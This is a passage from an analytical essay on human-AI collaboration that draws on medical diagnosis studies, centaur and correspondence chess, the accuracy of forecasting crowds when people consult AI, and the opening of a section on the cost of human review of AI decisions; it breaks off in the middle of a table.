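Less experienced doctors usually have the most to gain. In the glaucoma study, trainees improved by 14.2 points and experts by 8.6. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language models' suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. But in Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists also followed wrong ratings most often. Because junior staff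 are the least likely to catch a tool's mistakes, a hospital that gives them the tool needs good evidence that it is accurate on the cases they will see.

*Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* (Hinze) describes a British trial that randomly assigned 96 general practices to receive AI stethoscopes and training, while 109 carried on as usual. The practices served about 1.55 million adults. The stethoscopes did not significantly increase the number of heart failure diagnoses. *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* (Medcalf) attributes this mainly to inconsistent use by many doctors.

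Doctors who used the device as intended diagnosed more heart failure, and did so faster. But they may have used it mainly when they already suspected a problem, so this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Unless a health service has a realistic plan for getting doctors to use the device, the result for all the practices is a better guide to what it would gain by buying it.

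## Chess: judging when a human partner stops adding value

Chess gives clearer evidence than medicine about how long people stay useful to a system that outperforms them, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and people have played openly with computer help since the 1990s. In centaur chess, a person and an engine (a chess-playing program) play as one side. The person can consult the engine as much as she likes, but she chooses the moves. Since the mid-2000s, the engine has usually been strong enough to beat any unaided human.

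### Two amateurs with three computers

Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he tied Veselin Topalov 3–3 in the first centaur match, in which each player could consult a chess engine. In "The Chess Master and the Computer", a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. He thought the engines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove that, but an engine would plausibly add less to the player who already calculated better.

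In 2005, a series of online "freestyle" tournaments began, with teams allowed any number of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first one, which also included grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing the machines. In his essay he concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

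This is an explanation of one tournament, made after the result was known, though people often quote it as a general law. Nobody gave the same process to some teams and not others, so luck, preparation or the choice of software could also explain the win. Later wins aren't clear evidence for process either. An entry running on the chess supercomputer Hydra won the second tournament, and Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won the third and the sixth.

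A 2005 correspondence match gives better evidence that a person could still add something. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and can consult other engines. Arno Nickel, a German player whose rating in ordinary chess peaked at 2128, well below grandmaster level, won two games against Hydra and drew the third. But he may have had much more computing time per move than Hydra was designed to need, and three games is a tiny sample.

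### How good the moves were

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looked at the moves instead of the results. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers all eight freestyle tournaments in the main series, held from 2005 to 2008, and compares 850 performances by freestyle teams with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Regan graded the moves with Stockfish 4, a 2013 engine stronger than those the teams had used.

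Freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 when players were ranked by how often they chose the same move as Stockfish. They would have taken about half if they had matched Stockfish as often as the engines did. The other measure was average error, which is how much each move worsened the player's position by Stockfish's evaluation. Freestyle teams did slightly worse than the engines on this measure.

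The two measures can rank teams differently because a move that differs from Stockfish's may be almost as good. Suppose one team matches Stockfish on 8 moves out of 10 and loses the equivalent of 0.3 pawns on each of the other two, for an average error of 0.06 pawns. Another team matches on only 5 moves out of 10 but loses 0.02 pawns on each of the rest, for an average error of 0.01. The second team played better but would rank lower for agreement.

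Neither measure isolates what the people contributed. That would require comparing each team with its own engines, on the same computers and with the same time, with nobody choosing among the moves. Freestyle teams could run several engines and play a move that most of them favoured, which might well raise agreement with another engine even if the person had no chess skill. Time limits also differed, since the engines with the lowest average error played in long test matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while some freestyle events allowed only an hour plus 15 seconds a move.

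A count of the top 100 places is also a poor guide to how well the typical team played. Suppose that teams and engines agreed with Stockfish equally often on average and that both sets of scores followed a bell curve, but the teams' scores were spread 50% more widely. The teams would still take about 80 of the top 100 places, and most of the bottom 100 as well. Regan's results are consistent with some freestyle teams being excellent, but they are weak evidence that adding a person to an engine usually improved its play.

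### Wins that began with a human idea

The best evidence for the period since then comes from correspondence chess. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and a player can leave one running for days before choosing a move. Jon Edwards, an American who won its 32nd world championship in 2022, has described in detail what he thinks he added.

Edwards's best example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Before the game, Edwards had prepared a bishop move that engines rejected because it seemed to lose a knight. According to *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), the engines kept rejecting it for days. But four moves later White could sacrifice the bishop and force a win, which the engines confirmed when Edwards ran them from that later position. He knew where to look because he had written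 a book about that sacrifice.

Edwards's *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes another win, which came from an endgame. The engines of the time preferred a line that left White a pawn ahead, but Edwards saw that the extra pawn was worthless because Black could block it permanently. He chose a different endgame, whose winning chances lay too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate, and won.

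In both games Edwards decided what the engine should examine, and in the Lobanov game he also used it to check his idea. He calls such moves "computer checked but human inspired". This has an advantage over the overrides in the medical studies, because the engine could expose a bad idea before he played it. But the evidence is one champion's account of games he won. It doesn't include the hours he spent on ideas that led nowhere, or show whether his engines would have found another way to win.

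Edwards doesn't think human ideas are enough on their own. He ran two servers that together could examine nearly 100 million positions a second, and he attributes Russian players' poor results in a recent team event mainly to sanctions that kept them from buying powerful computers.

By the time of the final Edwards won, even his own ideas no longer produced wins. He spent 119 moves trying to beat Sergey Osipov with a slow plan to force one of Black's pawns forward. The engines couldn't help him choose the plan because they often rated more than a dozen moves as exactly equal. A person can fairly safely choose among moves that a system rates as equal, because she loses little if her plan is useless. Edwards needed 37 moves to force the pawn to the square he wanted. Forcing it further would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50.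 He tried something else, and the game was drawn.

### A world final without a real win

Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws. He says one win came from a clerical error. The other was against Steffen Bock, who lost 13 of 16 games, reportedly after quitting the tournament.

Wins have become rare in world championship finals, as the table shows. The figures for the 17th final come from the standings in Chessgames.com's *17th Correspondence World Championship (2002)*, those for the 29th from ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*, and those for the 32nd from the results Edwards printed with his article.

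| Final | Began | Games | Games with a winner | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 2002 | 136 | 58 | Two players lost 26 of them |
| 29th | 2015 | 136 | 13 | No player lost more than 3 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 17 | One player lost 13 of them |
| 33rd | 2022 | 136 | 10 | All followed one player's death |
| 34th | 2024 | 105 | None so far | 54% of games finished |

In the 33rd final, nobody won a game by outplaying an opponent. According to ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), 126 games were drawn, and the only 10 wins came because Aleksandr Dronov, a former world champion, died suddenly. The ten players credited with those wins had drawn all their other games, so they share the title. This fits a forum thread from the time, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, in which Uski (2023) counted 55 draws and no wins in late November 2023. Dronov died on December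 7, and by the end of the month there were nine wins. Dronov's game against Olaf Hesse, one of the ten, appears in ICCF's *World Championship 33 Final* as an ordinary 1–0 after White's 47th move. Someone who counted wins from the game records alone would mistake it for evidence that players could still beat each other.

The 34th final has 15 players and began in December 2024. Tani (2026) says in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of its games have finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" That is about 57 games. The rest may be harder to draw, since players tend to settle the quiet games first.

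Stronger engines are the most likely reason for the change. Edwards reviewed his old correspondence games with new neural-network engines and found serious errors in almost every game. Players used to win by making fewer such errors than their opponents, but engines now catch nearly all of them for both sides.

### Why the draws can't settle the question

Each of these games is between two partnerships of a person and an engine, with neither an engine alone nor a person alone as a baseline. So we can't conclude from the draws that the people have become useless, or even that they hold their engines back.

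In chess, small errors also tend not to change the result. Suppose White starts with an advantage worth 0.3 pawns and needs an advantage of about 1 pawn to force a win. The game will be a draw whether a person's choices reduce White's advantage by 0.2 pawns over the whole game or increase it by 0.2. The result is the same whether she helped, hurt or did nothing, as long as her effect is too small to turn the draw into a win or a loss.

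Engines draw with each other for the same reason. The Spectator reports that engine matches have even fewer decisive games than matches between the best humans, so the Top Chess Engine Championship starts its games from risky, unbalanced positions. *ICCF tries to value draws*, a thread that Uski started on a computer chess forum, describes an experimental correspondence tournament that also starts games from such positions.

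A match from unbalanced starting positions would be a good way to test whether the human partner adds value. A centaur, meaning a human working with an engine, would play against the same engine alone, with the same hardware and time. Each side would play each position once as White and once as Black, so that neither gained from having the better starting positions. If the centaur scored more than half the points, the person would be adding something.

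From the normal starting position, the same test would take far too long. Suppose that 5% of games had a winner and the centaur won 60% of those. The organisers would need about 190 decisive games, and so about 3,900 games in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this advantage. Nearly 29 world championship finals, each lasting two or three years, would be needed to produce that many games.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a 2017 freestyle tournament that engines could enter without a human partner. An engine called Zor came first, and the best centaur (a human playing with an engine) came third. The entrants used different engines and hardware, and one tournament is limited evidence, but the centaurs had clearly lost their earlier lead. Kasparov said that year that a centaur with the right operator could still beat the best machines.

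The recent finals include one clear example of a human partner doing harm, the clerical error that gave Edwards a win. An engine connected directly to the server would not have entered the wrong move. Now that engines make so few mistakes, slips like this account for a large share of the errors that still decide games.

### When the strongest move is the wrong one

In centaur chess the person has the final say on every move. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) uses two games to study what happens when a strong player and a weak one share control and can't consult each other.

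In the first setup, each team has a strong engine and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them plays it. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chooses the move. People also play hand and brain, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain, he often picks a second-best move because it suits his partner.

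The weak partner was Maia 1100, an engine trained to play like people with a rating of 1100 on the website Lichess, which is better than only about a fifth of players there. The opposing team paired an identical copy of Maia with Leela, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. So the only difference between the teams was the strong partner, and Hamade and colleagues built three replacements for Leela:

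- The tree agent searches ahead using only Maia's own predictions and evaluations, so it plans for the moves a weak player would make.
- The expector agent looks two moves ahead (one by each side), considers every way the coin tosses could fall, and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning.
- The attuned agent is a version of Leela with extra training on games that Leela and Maia played as a team.

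All three agents were far weaker than Leela at ordinary chess, but their teams beat Leela's. With a win counted as 1 point and a draw as half a point, the expector scored 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, the attuned agent 12.5% and the tree agent 0.5%. In the coin-toss game, the expector's team did best, with 66.5% of the points against Leela's team. The tree agent, though the weakest at ordinary chess, was the best partner in hand and brain, where its team scored 60%.

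The best move for a strong engine playing alone can be a worse choice when a weak partner may play next. In an invented example, the engine chooses between two moves, and a coin toss then decides whether it or its partner plays their side's next move. The first option leads to a sharp position with only one good continuation, which the partner will probably miss. Their chance of winning is 70% if the engine plays next and 30% if the partner does. The second leads to a quieter position, where the chances are 62% and 58%. An engine that assumes it will stay in control picks the first option, although its average chance of winning is 50%, compared with 60% for the second.

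The right choice depends on how often the partner takes over. If she plays the next move with probability *q*, the sharp move is worth 70 − 40*q* and the other option 62 − 4*q*, so the sharp move is better only if *q* is below about 22%. A system should therefore play as well as it can if it almost never hands over control, but leave its partner a position she can manage if it often does.

Hamade and colleagues found this trade-off in the games themselves. They measured how much each move reduced the team's chance of winning, in percentage points, by a strong engine's estimate. These are the averages for the expector's coin-toss games against Leela:

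| | Strong partner's moves | Maia's moves | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector's team | 1.37 | 3.37 | 2.37 |
| Leela's team | 1.16 | 4.21 | 2.69 |

The expector gave up 0.21 points a move compared with Leela, and Maia's moves improved by 0.84 points.

Part of that improvement came from weakening the opponents rather than helping the partner. The expector helped its partner but also set traps that made the opposing Maia's moves worse. The attuned agent showed no immediate helping effect, and won partly through traps and partly through longer-term effects on the kind of position that arose. In hand and brain, the tree agent's choices of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse than Maia's unprompted ones, and it seems to have won by provoking larger errors from its opponents. A doctor working with a diagnostic system has no opponent, so 66.5% overstates what a similar design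 could do for her.

Playing more like Maia does not by itself explain why the weaker agents were better partners. Hamade and colleagues tested this explanation by having Maia play alone against Leela and its Maia partner under hand-and-brain rules. Maia scored 40%, so a strong partner is worth having even when it is poorly adapted to its teammate.

The agents' results also depended on how well their design matched their partner. The researchers replaced Maia 1100 with 23 models that each imitated a particular Lichess player, and gave the expector only a generic model of a player with a similar rating. Its median score fell from 66.5% to 53.3%, though it still clearly beat Leela with 18 of the 23. Agents designed for Maia lost when paired with a weakened version of Stockfish that was as strong as Maia but played very differently. Agents designed for a stronger Maia also worked well with the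 weaker one, but the reverse was not always true. No humans played in these games, so whether people would gain as much has not been tested.

### How far the lessons reach

Coaches and commentators know this problem from human players who copy an engine's recommended move without seeing its purpose, then go wrong on the next one. Hamade and colleagues compare the coin-toss game to a self-driving car that may have to hand over to its driver at any moment. A junior doctor could face the same problem after starting a treatment on a system's advice and then having to manage the complications without it. A buyer who tests such a system only on its own recommendations will miss the harm, because it appears in the decisions people make afterwards.

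The decline of the centaur is harder to generalize to other work. In chess, the person and the engine have the same information about the position, so she can add only a better idea of what to look at. Even so, twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Edwards was still finding winning ideas that engines had rejected. A doctor who can examine the patient, or a loan officer who has met the borrower, may stay useful for longer after a system becomes more accurate than she is overall.

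Other features of chess make it unusually easy for a person to help. The rules never change, so lessons from old games still hold. A player can test her idea with an engine before committing to it, whereas a doctor who overrides a system often can't find out whether she was right until after the treatment, if at all. The player and the engine also share the goal of winning. In work where the system's goal differs from the delegator's, a person can be worth keeping because she notices the difference, and chess results don't measure that contribution.

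An organisation can borrow the engine championships' method of testing and compare people using the system with the system alone on difficult past cases, where the answer was not obvious at the time. If both get nearly every routine case right, routine cases won't show whether the people contribute anything.

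## Combining many forecasts without losing independence

An organisation can forecast next year's sales, or the chance of a strike, by asking many people and averaging their answers. These averages are often very accurate, but only because people make different mistakes. If everyone consults the same AI first, the group's forecast can get worse even as each member's own forecast improves, as in the earlier example of the five voters.

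### Why averages beat individuals

Suppose two forecasters put the chance of a strike at 60% and 90%, and the strike happens. The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two forecasters score 0.16 and 0.01, or 0.085 on average. Their average forecast, 75%, scores 0.0625, which is better. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, set out the general rule, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994:

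error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the average

Each forecast here is 0.15 from the average, and 0.15² is 0.0225, the difference between 0.085 and 0.0625. Since squared distances can't be negative, the average forecast never does worse than the individual forecasts do on average, though it can do worse than the best of them, as it did here.

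Over many questions, the gain depends on how often errors go in the same direction. If *n* forecasters each have error variance *s*², and any two of them have errors with correlation *r*, the error variance of their average is

*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The formula comes from adding the *n* variances of *s*² and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r* × *s*², then dividing by *n*². As *n* grows, (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks towards zero, but *r* does not change, because averaging can't cancel an error that everyone shares. With *s*² = 1 and *r* = 0.1, the average of 100 forecasters has a variance of 0.109, about the same as the average of nine independent forecasters. Adding more forecasters cannot bring the variance below 0.1.

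### When everyone asks the same model

Suppose the 100 forecasters can all consult a model whose errors are unrelated to theirs and have a variance of 0.5, half that of any one person's. Each person forecasts most accurately by giving two-thirds of the weight to the model and one-third to her own judgment, which reduces her error variance from 1 to 0.33.

If everyone does this, the average of their forecasts is one-third of the old crowd average plus two-thirds of the model's forecast. Its variance is

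(1/9) × 0.109 + (4/9) × 0.5 = 0.23

This is more than double the crowd's 0.109 without the model. In the formula, *s*² has fallen to 0.33, but *r* has risen from 0.1 to 0.7 because two-thirds of every forecast is now the same number.

The organiser could instead collect everyone's forecasts before anyone sees the model's, average them, and then add the model's forecast once. The best weight for the model's forecast is then 0.109/(0.109 + 0.5), or 0.18, and the variance falls to 0.09. The table repeats the calculation for stronger models, with the variance of the crowd's average without a model fixed at 0.109.

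| Model alone | One person using the model | Average of people who each used it | Model added once | Its weight when added once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.090 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.071 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.052 | 52% |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 84% |

Private consultation improves the crowd's forecast only when the model's variance is below about 0.14, meaning the model is almost as accurate as the whole crowd. Adding the model's forecast once is always better than private consultation, but the difference is small when the model is very strong.

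Individual forecasters have no incentive to protect the crowd's accuracy. If each gave the first model a weight of only 18%, the average would be as good as when the organiser adds the model, but each person's variance would be 0.69 instead of 0.33. Someone paid for her own accuracy will give the model much more weight. Giving AI advice too little weight is a mistake for a person deciding alone, but it improves the crowd's average.

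The example assumes that errors average out to zero, that people are equally accurate and know the right weights, and, most importantly, that the model's errors are independent of theirs. Suppose the forecasters' shared error comes from misleading news reports that the model has also absorbed. Adding the first model once, at the best possible weight, would then lower the crowd's variance only from 0.109 to 0.1088. The organiser might not suspect a problem, because the correlation between the model's errors and any one person's would be only 0.14.

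In the experiments reported in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021), AI advice made people's choices more accurate but also more alike, and it reduced the knowledge they had that the AI lacked. In simulations based on those choices, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. Personalising the advice worked well for both individuals and groups.

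### Juries, opinion leaders and herds

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a similar result for votes. If voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Suppose these voters also hear from an opinion leader who is right 80% of the time, and each voter copies the leader's answer on a random half of the questions. Each voter's accuracy rises to 70%, but the majority's falls to 80%. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right only 30% of the time, so the majority is almost always wrong too.

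The philosopher David Estlund argued in a 1994 paper that opinion leaders don't necessarily undermine the theorem. Under some conditions, deferring to them can make voters more competent while their votes remain independent. The result depends on how often voters defer. If each voter in the example copied the leader on only one question in ten, each would still be right 54% of the time when the leader was wrong. A very large group would then outvote the leader in nearly all of those cases, although a group of 101 would be right only about 96% of the time overall. Once voters copy the leader on more than one question in six, no group is large enough to reliably correct the leader's errors.

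People who decide one after another can lose their independence even without a leader. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee described 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. A has a slightly better reputation, but 99 of the people have private information that B is better. The one person whose information favours A chooses first and picks A. The second person sees that choice, sets her own information aside and follows, and so does everyone after her. They all eat at the worse restaurant, even though each person's decision is reasonable.

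Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published a similar model the same year. If each person's private information is right 70% of the time, and people whose evidence is evenly balanced toss a coin, the herd that eventually forms is right only about 75% of the time, however many people join it. A majority vote of 101 people who had not seen each other's choices would almost never be wrong.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested social influence in 2011 by asking 144 students in Zurich to estimate geographical facts and crime statistics. Some could see other students' estimates and revise their own. Their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall.

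One critic, Simon Farrell, replied that the individual students had become more accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby's rule explains how both findings can be true. If the members' forecasts move closer together while the error of their average stays the same, the average error of the individual forecasts must fall. So social influence can help people who act on their own estimates, even if it doesn't help someone who uses only the average.

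Becker, Brackbill and Centola found in 2017 that discussion can also improve the average. The group's estimate became more accurate when everyone in the network had the same number of contacts. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not this brought it closer to the truth. An AI that everybody consults would have the same central position.

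AI help does not necessarily make people's errors more alike when they later work without it. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes an experiment in diagnosing cancer. People who had never had AI help were right 78% of the time alone and 82% as committees, compared with 87% for committees if their errors had been independent. People who had used an AI on the first 15 cases, then worked without it, were right 88% of the time alone and 93% as committees, compared with 96% if their errors had been independent. They were more accurate, and their committees lost 3 percentage points to shared errors rather than 5. People who instead had the AI's help during training also became more accurate, but their committees lost slightly more to shared errors than those of the group without AI.

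### How much AI models err together

An organisation might try to restore independence by having people use different models, but this works only if the models make different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for forecasts on 568 questions that had already been settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15%.

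Some of that correlation comes from the events themselves, because all three forecasts are compared with the same outcome. Suppose two people forecast events that happen half the time, and each always says 50%, give or take a random 14 points. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.93, even though neither has influenced the other and they share no bias. Averaging can't remove the uncertainty about the events, so Spiro's figure fairly indicates how little averaging helps, but it overstates how much the models share flaws.

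In the crowd example, spreading the 100 forecasters evenly over four models would lower the crowd's variance from 0.23 to 0.07 if the models' errors were independent, but only to 0.20 if those errors had a correlation of 0.77.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models had already influenced human forecasts, using 179 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but movement towards the truth explained this. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the estimated size, and it covered a time when few forecasters would have been using AI.

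Models that are less similar to the others improve a group's forecasts more than their own scores suggest. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best mix used four of the models. Replacing Grok 4, only the third most accurate by itself, lowered the mix's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely substitute for the other. The team chose the best mix on the same questions they used to score it, so these figures are rough.

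In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined pairs of weaker models, using weights based on separate past questions. In 11 of 16 comparisons, at least one pair did better than the strongest single model. Each comparison included about 70 pairs, so luck may have helped some of the winners. Adding more models did not consistently improve the results.

### Professional forecasters against bots

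Metaculus runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters and many AI forecasting bots answer some of the same questions. It combines each side's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and compares the professionals with the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. In spring 2026, they trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a margin of error from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer. Neither 2026 result is clear enough to show which side was better.

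The bots did better as a team than individually. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and the best bot trailed the professional team by 4.51 points. Adding weak bots made the team worse, though. In summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been among the most accurate in past forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems could no longer be statistically distinguished from the superforecasters' median.

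Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what this means. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated them, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. Many of the questions concern sports, weather or financial data, which suit machines. AI systems may also be copying market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that researchers test so many systems that one could beat the human score by luck.

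The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. The superforecasters also saw market prices, which makes it harder to raise the copying objection against the AI systems alone. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, ten days after the price the forecasters had seen. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was clearly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests, but the superforecasters' median and the disputed AI system from Cassi came closest.

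Most of these objections don't apply to the Metaculus results. The professionals made new forecasts on the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus combined these into a team forecast. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Before the two close results of 2026, Good Judgment itself cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus as useful evidence. It also noted that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. It is unknown whether AI does as well on questions about the next decade.

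### What happens when forecasters use AI

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a trial by Schoenegger and colleagues in which 991 participants made forecasts with help from an AI model. Participants with either a good assistant or one the researchers had told to be overconfident were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. The researchers found no consistent sign that the help made people's forecasts so alike that the crowd's average got worse. But participants answered only six questions, so this is a weak test of the crowd example.

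*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a smaller pilot with questions from Polymarket, a betting site. Ming gave some participants an AI and later sorted them by how they had used it. The table gives their Brier scores, multiplied by 100.

| | People | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 3.5 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
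| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |

The 42 people with an AI had an average error of about 13.5, not much better than people without one and far worse than the AI alone. People who deferred to the AI had almost twice its error, and the best group's error was slightly higher than the market's. These averages don't support Ming's conclusions that the people who deferred matched the AI and that the best group matched or beat the market.

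The group that checked its own guesses did worse than someone would by answering 50% to every question, which scores 25. That looks like impairment, but the group had only nine people, and nobody assigned them to use the AI that way. Participants also discussed the questions in teams of three, so their forecasts were not independent, and the results are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent forecasters.

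### Whether human forecasts still improve an AI's

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that earlier language models became 17% to 28% more accurate when they saw the median human forecast. Averaging that forecast with the one the model had made alone was more accurate still. Like the people in the crowd example, the models made poorer use of the other side's forecast than an organiser who combined the two afterwards.

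Market prices, which come largely from human bets, have also helped more recent models. Dominus reports that ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the market price, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50. They scored 68.1 with the price, but would have scored 70.9 by just repeating it. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average of several language models' forecasts had about twice the market's Brier score (lower is better), perhaps because traders keep responding to each other and to news. Neither result shows what people could add to the best forecasting bots, which search for news and combine several models.

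Tests that combined human and AI forecasts directly have had mixed results:

- *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest to predict which new ventures would do best. Combining the best human's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a worse result than the model alone.
- Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, had people and simple software agents bet on whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. Markets with both did at least as well as markets with only software in four fields, but not in marketing or education. With five findings per field, chance could explain the differences.
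- Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used ten sets of past judgments, mostly medical diagnoses and checks for false or misleading content. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. This was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice in all ten.

The best human in the venture contest may still have had something to add. An equal average of two forecasts with independent errors beats the better forecast only if the worse one has less than three times its error variance. Above that limit, a human forecast can still help if it gets a smaller weight.

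The improvement that Berger and colleagues found came from following the AI more often. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who received the AI's advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, while people who received its advice rejected it 80% of the time. The AI disagreed with the first person and was right in 21% of all cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in 13%. At those rates, the second person would settle disagreements correctly in about 21% of all cases, the same as simply following the AI. Keeping judgments separate clearly beat giving advice, but on these averages the people added nothing to the AI's accuracy, and between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person.

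The close Metaculus results are more encouraging for human forecasters. Metaculus scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. Under this rule, the average of two forecasts scores at least as well as the midpoint between their scores, and better if the forecasts differ. In summer the bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, so an average of the two teams' forecasts would have trailed the professionals by at most 0.13 points.

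Whenever the two teams disagreed, the average of their forecasts would have scored above the midpoint of their scores. Suppose the professionals put the chance of an event at 60% and the bots at 72%. Their average, 66%, scores 0.4 points above the midpoint if the event happens and 1.6 points above it if it doesn't. Disagreements of this size seem to have been common, since the teams' scores on a question typically differed by about 18 points in spring, which is also the gap in this example if the event happens. A combined team would therefore probably have beaten both the professionals and the bots. Metaculus could check this with forecasts it already has. If the bots pull far ahead, an equal average will stop helping, and the human forecasts should get less weight.

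Separate human forecasts may become hard to obtain. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. An organiser can preserve separate forecasts by recording people's first answers before they consult a model, as suggested earlier for reviewers, and asking afterwards which model each person used. The first answers can go into the average, and comparing them with later answers shows how far the model moved people. Comparing both sets with the outcomes would show whether the organisation loses more from shared errors than it gains from better individual forecasts.

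## What this implies for human oversight of advanced AI

People may oversee an AI system to correct its mistakes, or to keep authority over it in case its goals turn out to be wrong. To correct mistakes, a reviewer has to tell good decisions from bad ones case by case, which gets harder as systems improve. People can keep authority even if they correct almost no individual decisions, as long as they can notice that something is wrong with the system as a whole, stop it, and carry on without it.

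### Reviewing decisions when errors are rare

Suppose an AI makes 100,000 decisions a year for a benefits agency, and 100 of them contain a serious error. Reviewers look at every decision before it takes effect. They catch 30 of the serious errors, miss the other 70, and wrongly block 2% of the 99,900 good decisions, or 1,998. The review lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 97.9%.

These reviewers catch 30 serious errors, whereas blocking 2% of decisions at random would catch about 2. They still do more harm than good by a simple count, because good decisions outnumber serious errors by about 1,000 to 1.

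But the agency should consider costs as well as accuracy. The reviewers block 1,998 good decisions and catch 30 serious errors, or about 67 wrongful blocks for each error caught. Before counting the reviewers' time, review therefore saves money if a serious error costs more than 67 times as much as a wrongful block. If a wrongful block costs $50 and a serious error costs $10,000, review saves about $200,000 a year. The reviewers' time costs about $133,000, at two minutes per decision and $40 an hour, so review is still worthwhile.

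The table shows how this changes if the system becomes ten times safer, or if the agency can pick out 5,000 risky decisions that contain 60 of the 100 serious errors. The reviewers' skill stays the same.

| | Serious errors caught | Good decisions blocked | Review pays if a serious error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 30 of 100 | 1,998 | 67 wrongful blocks |
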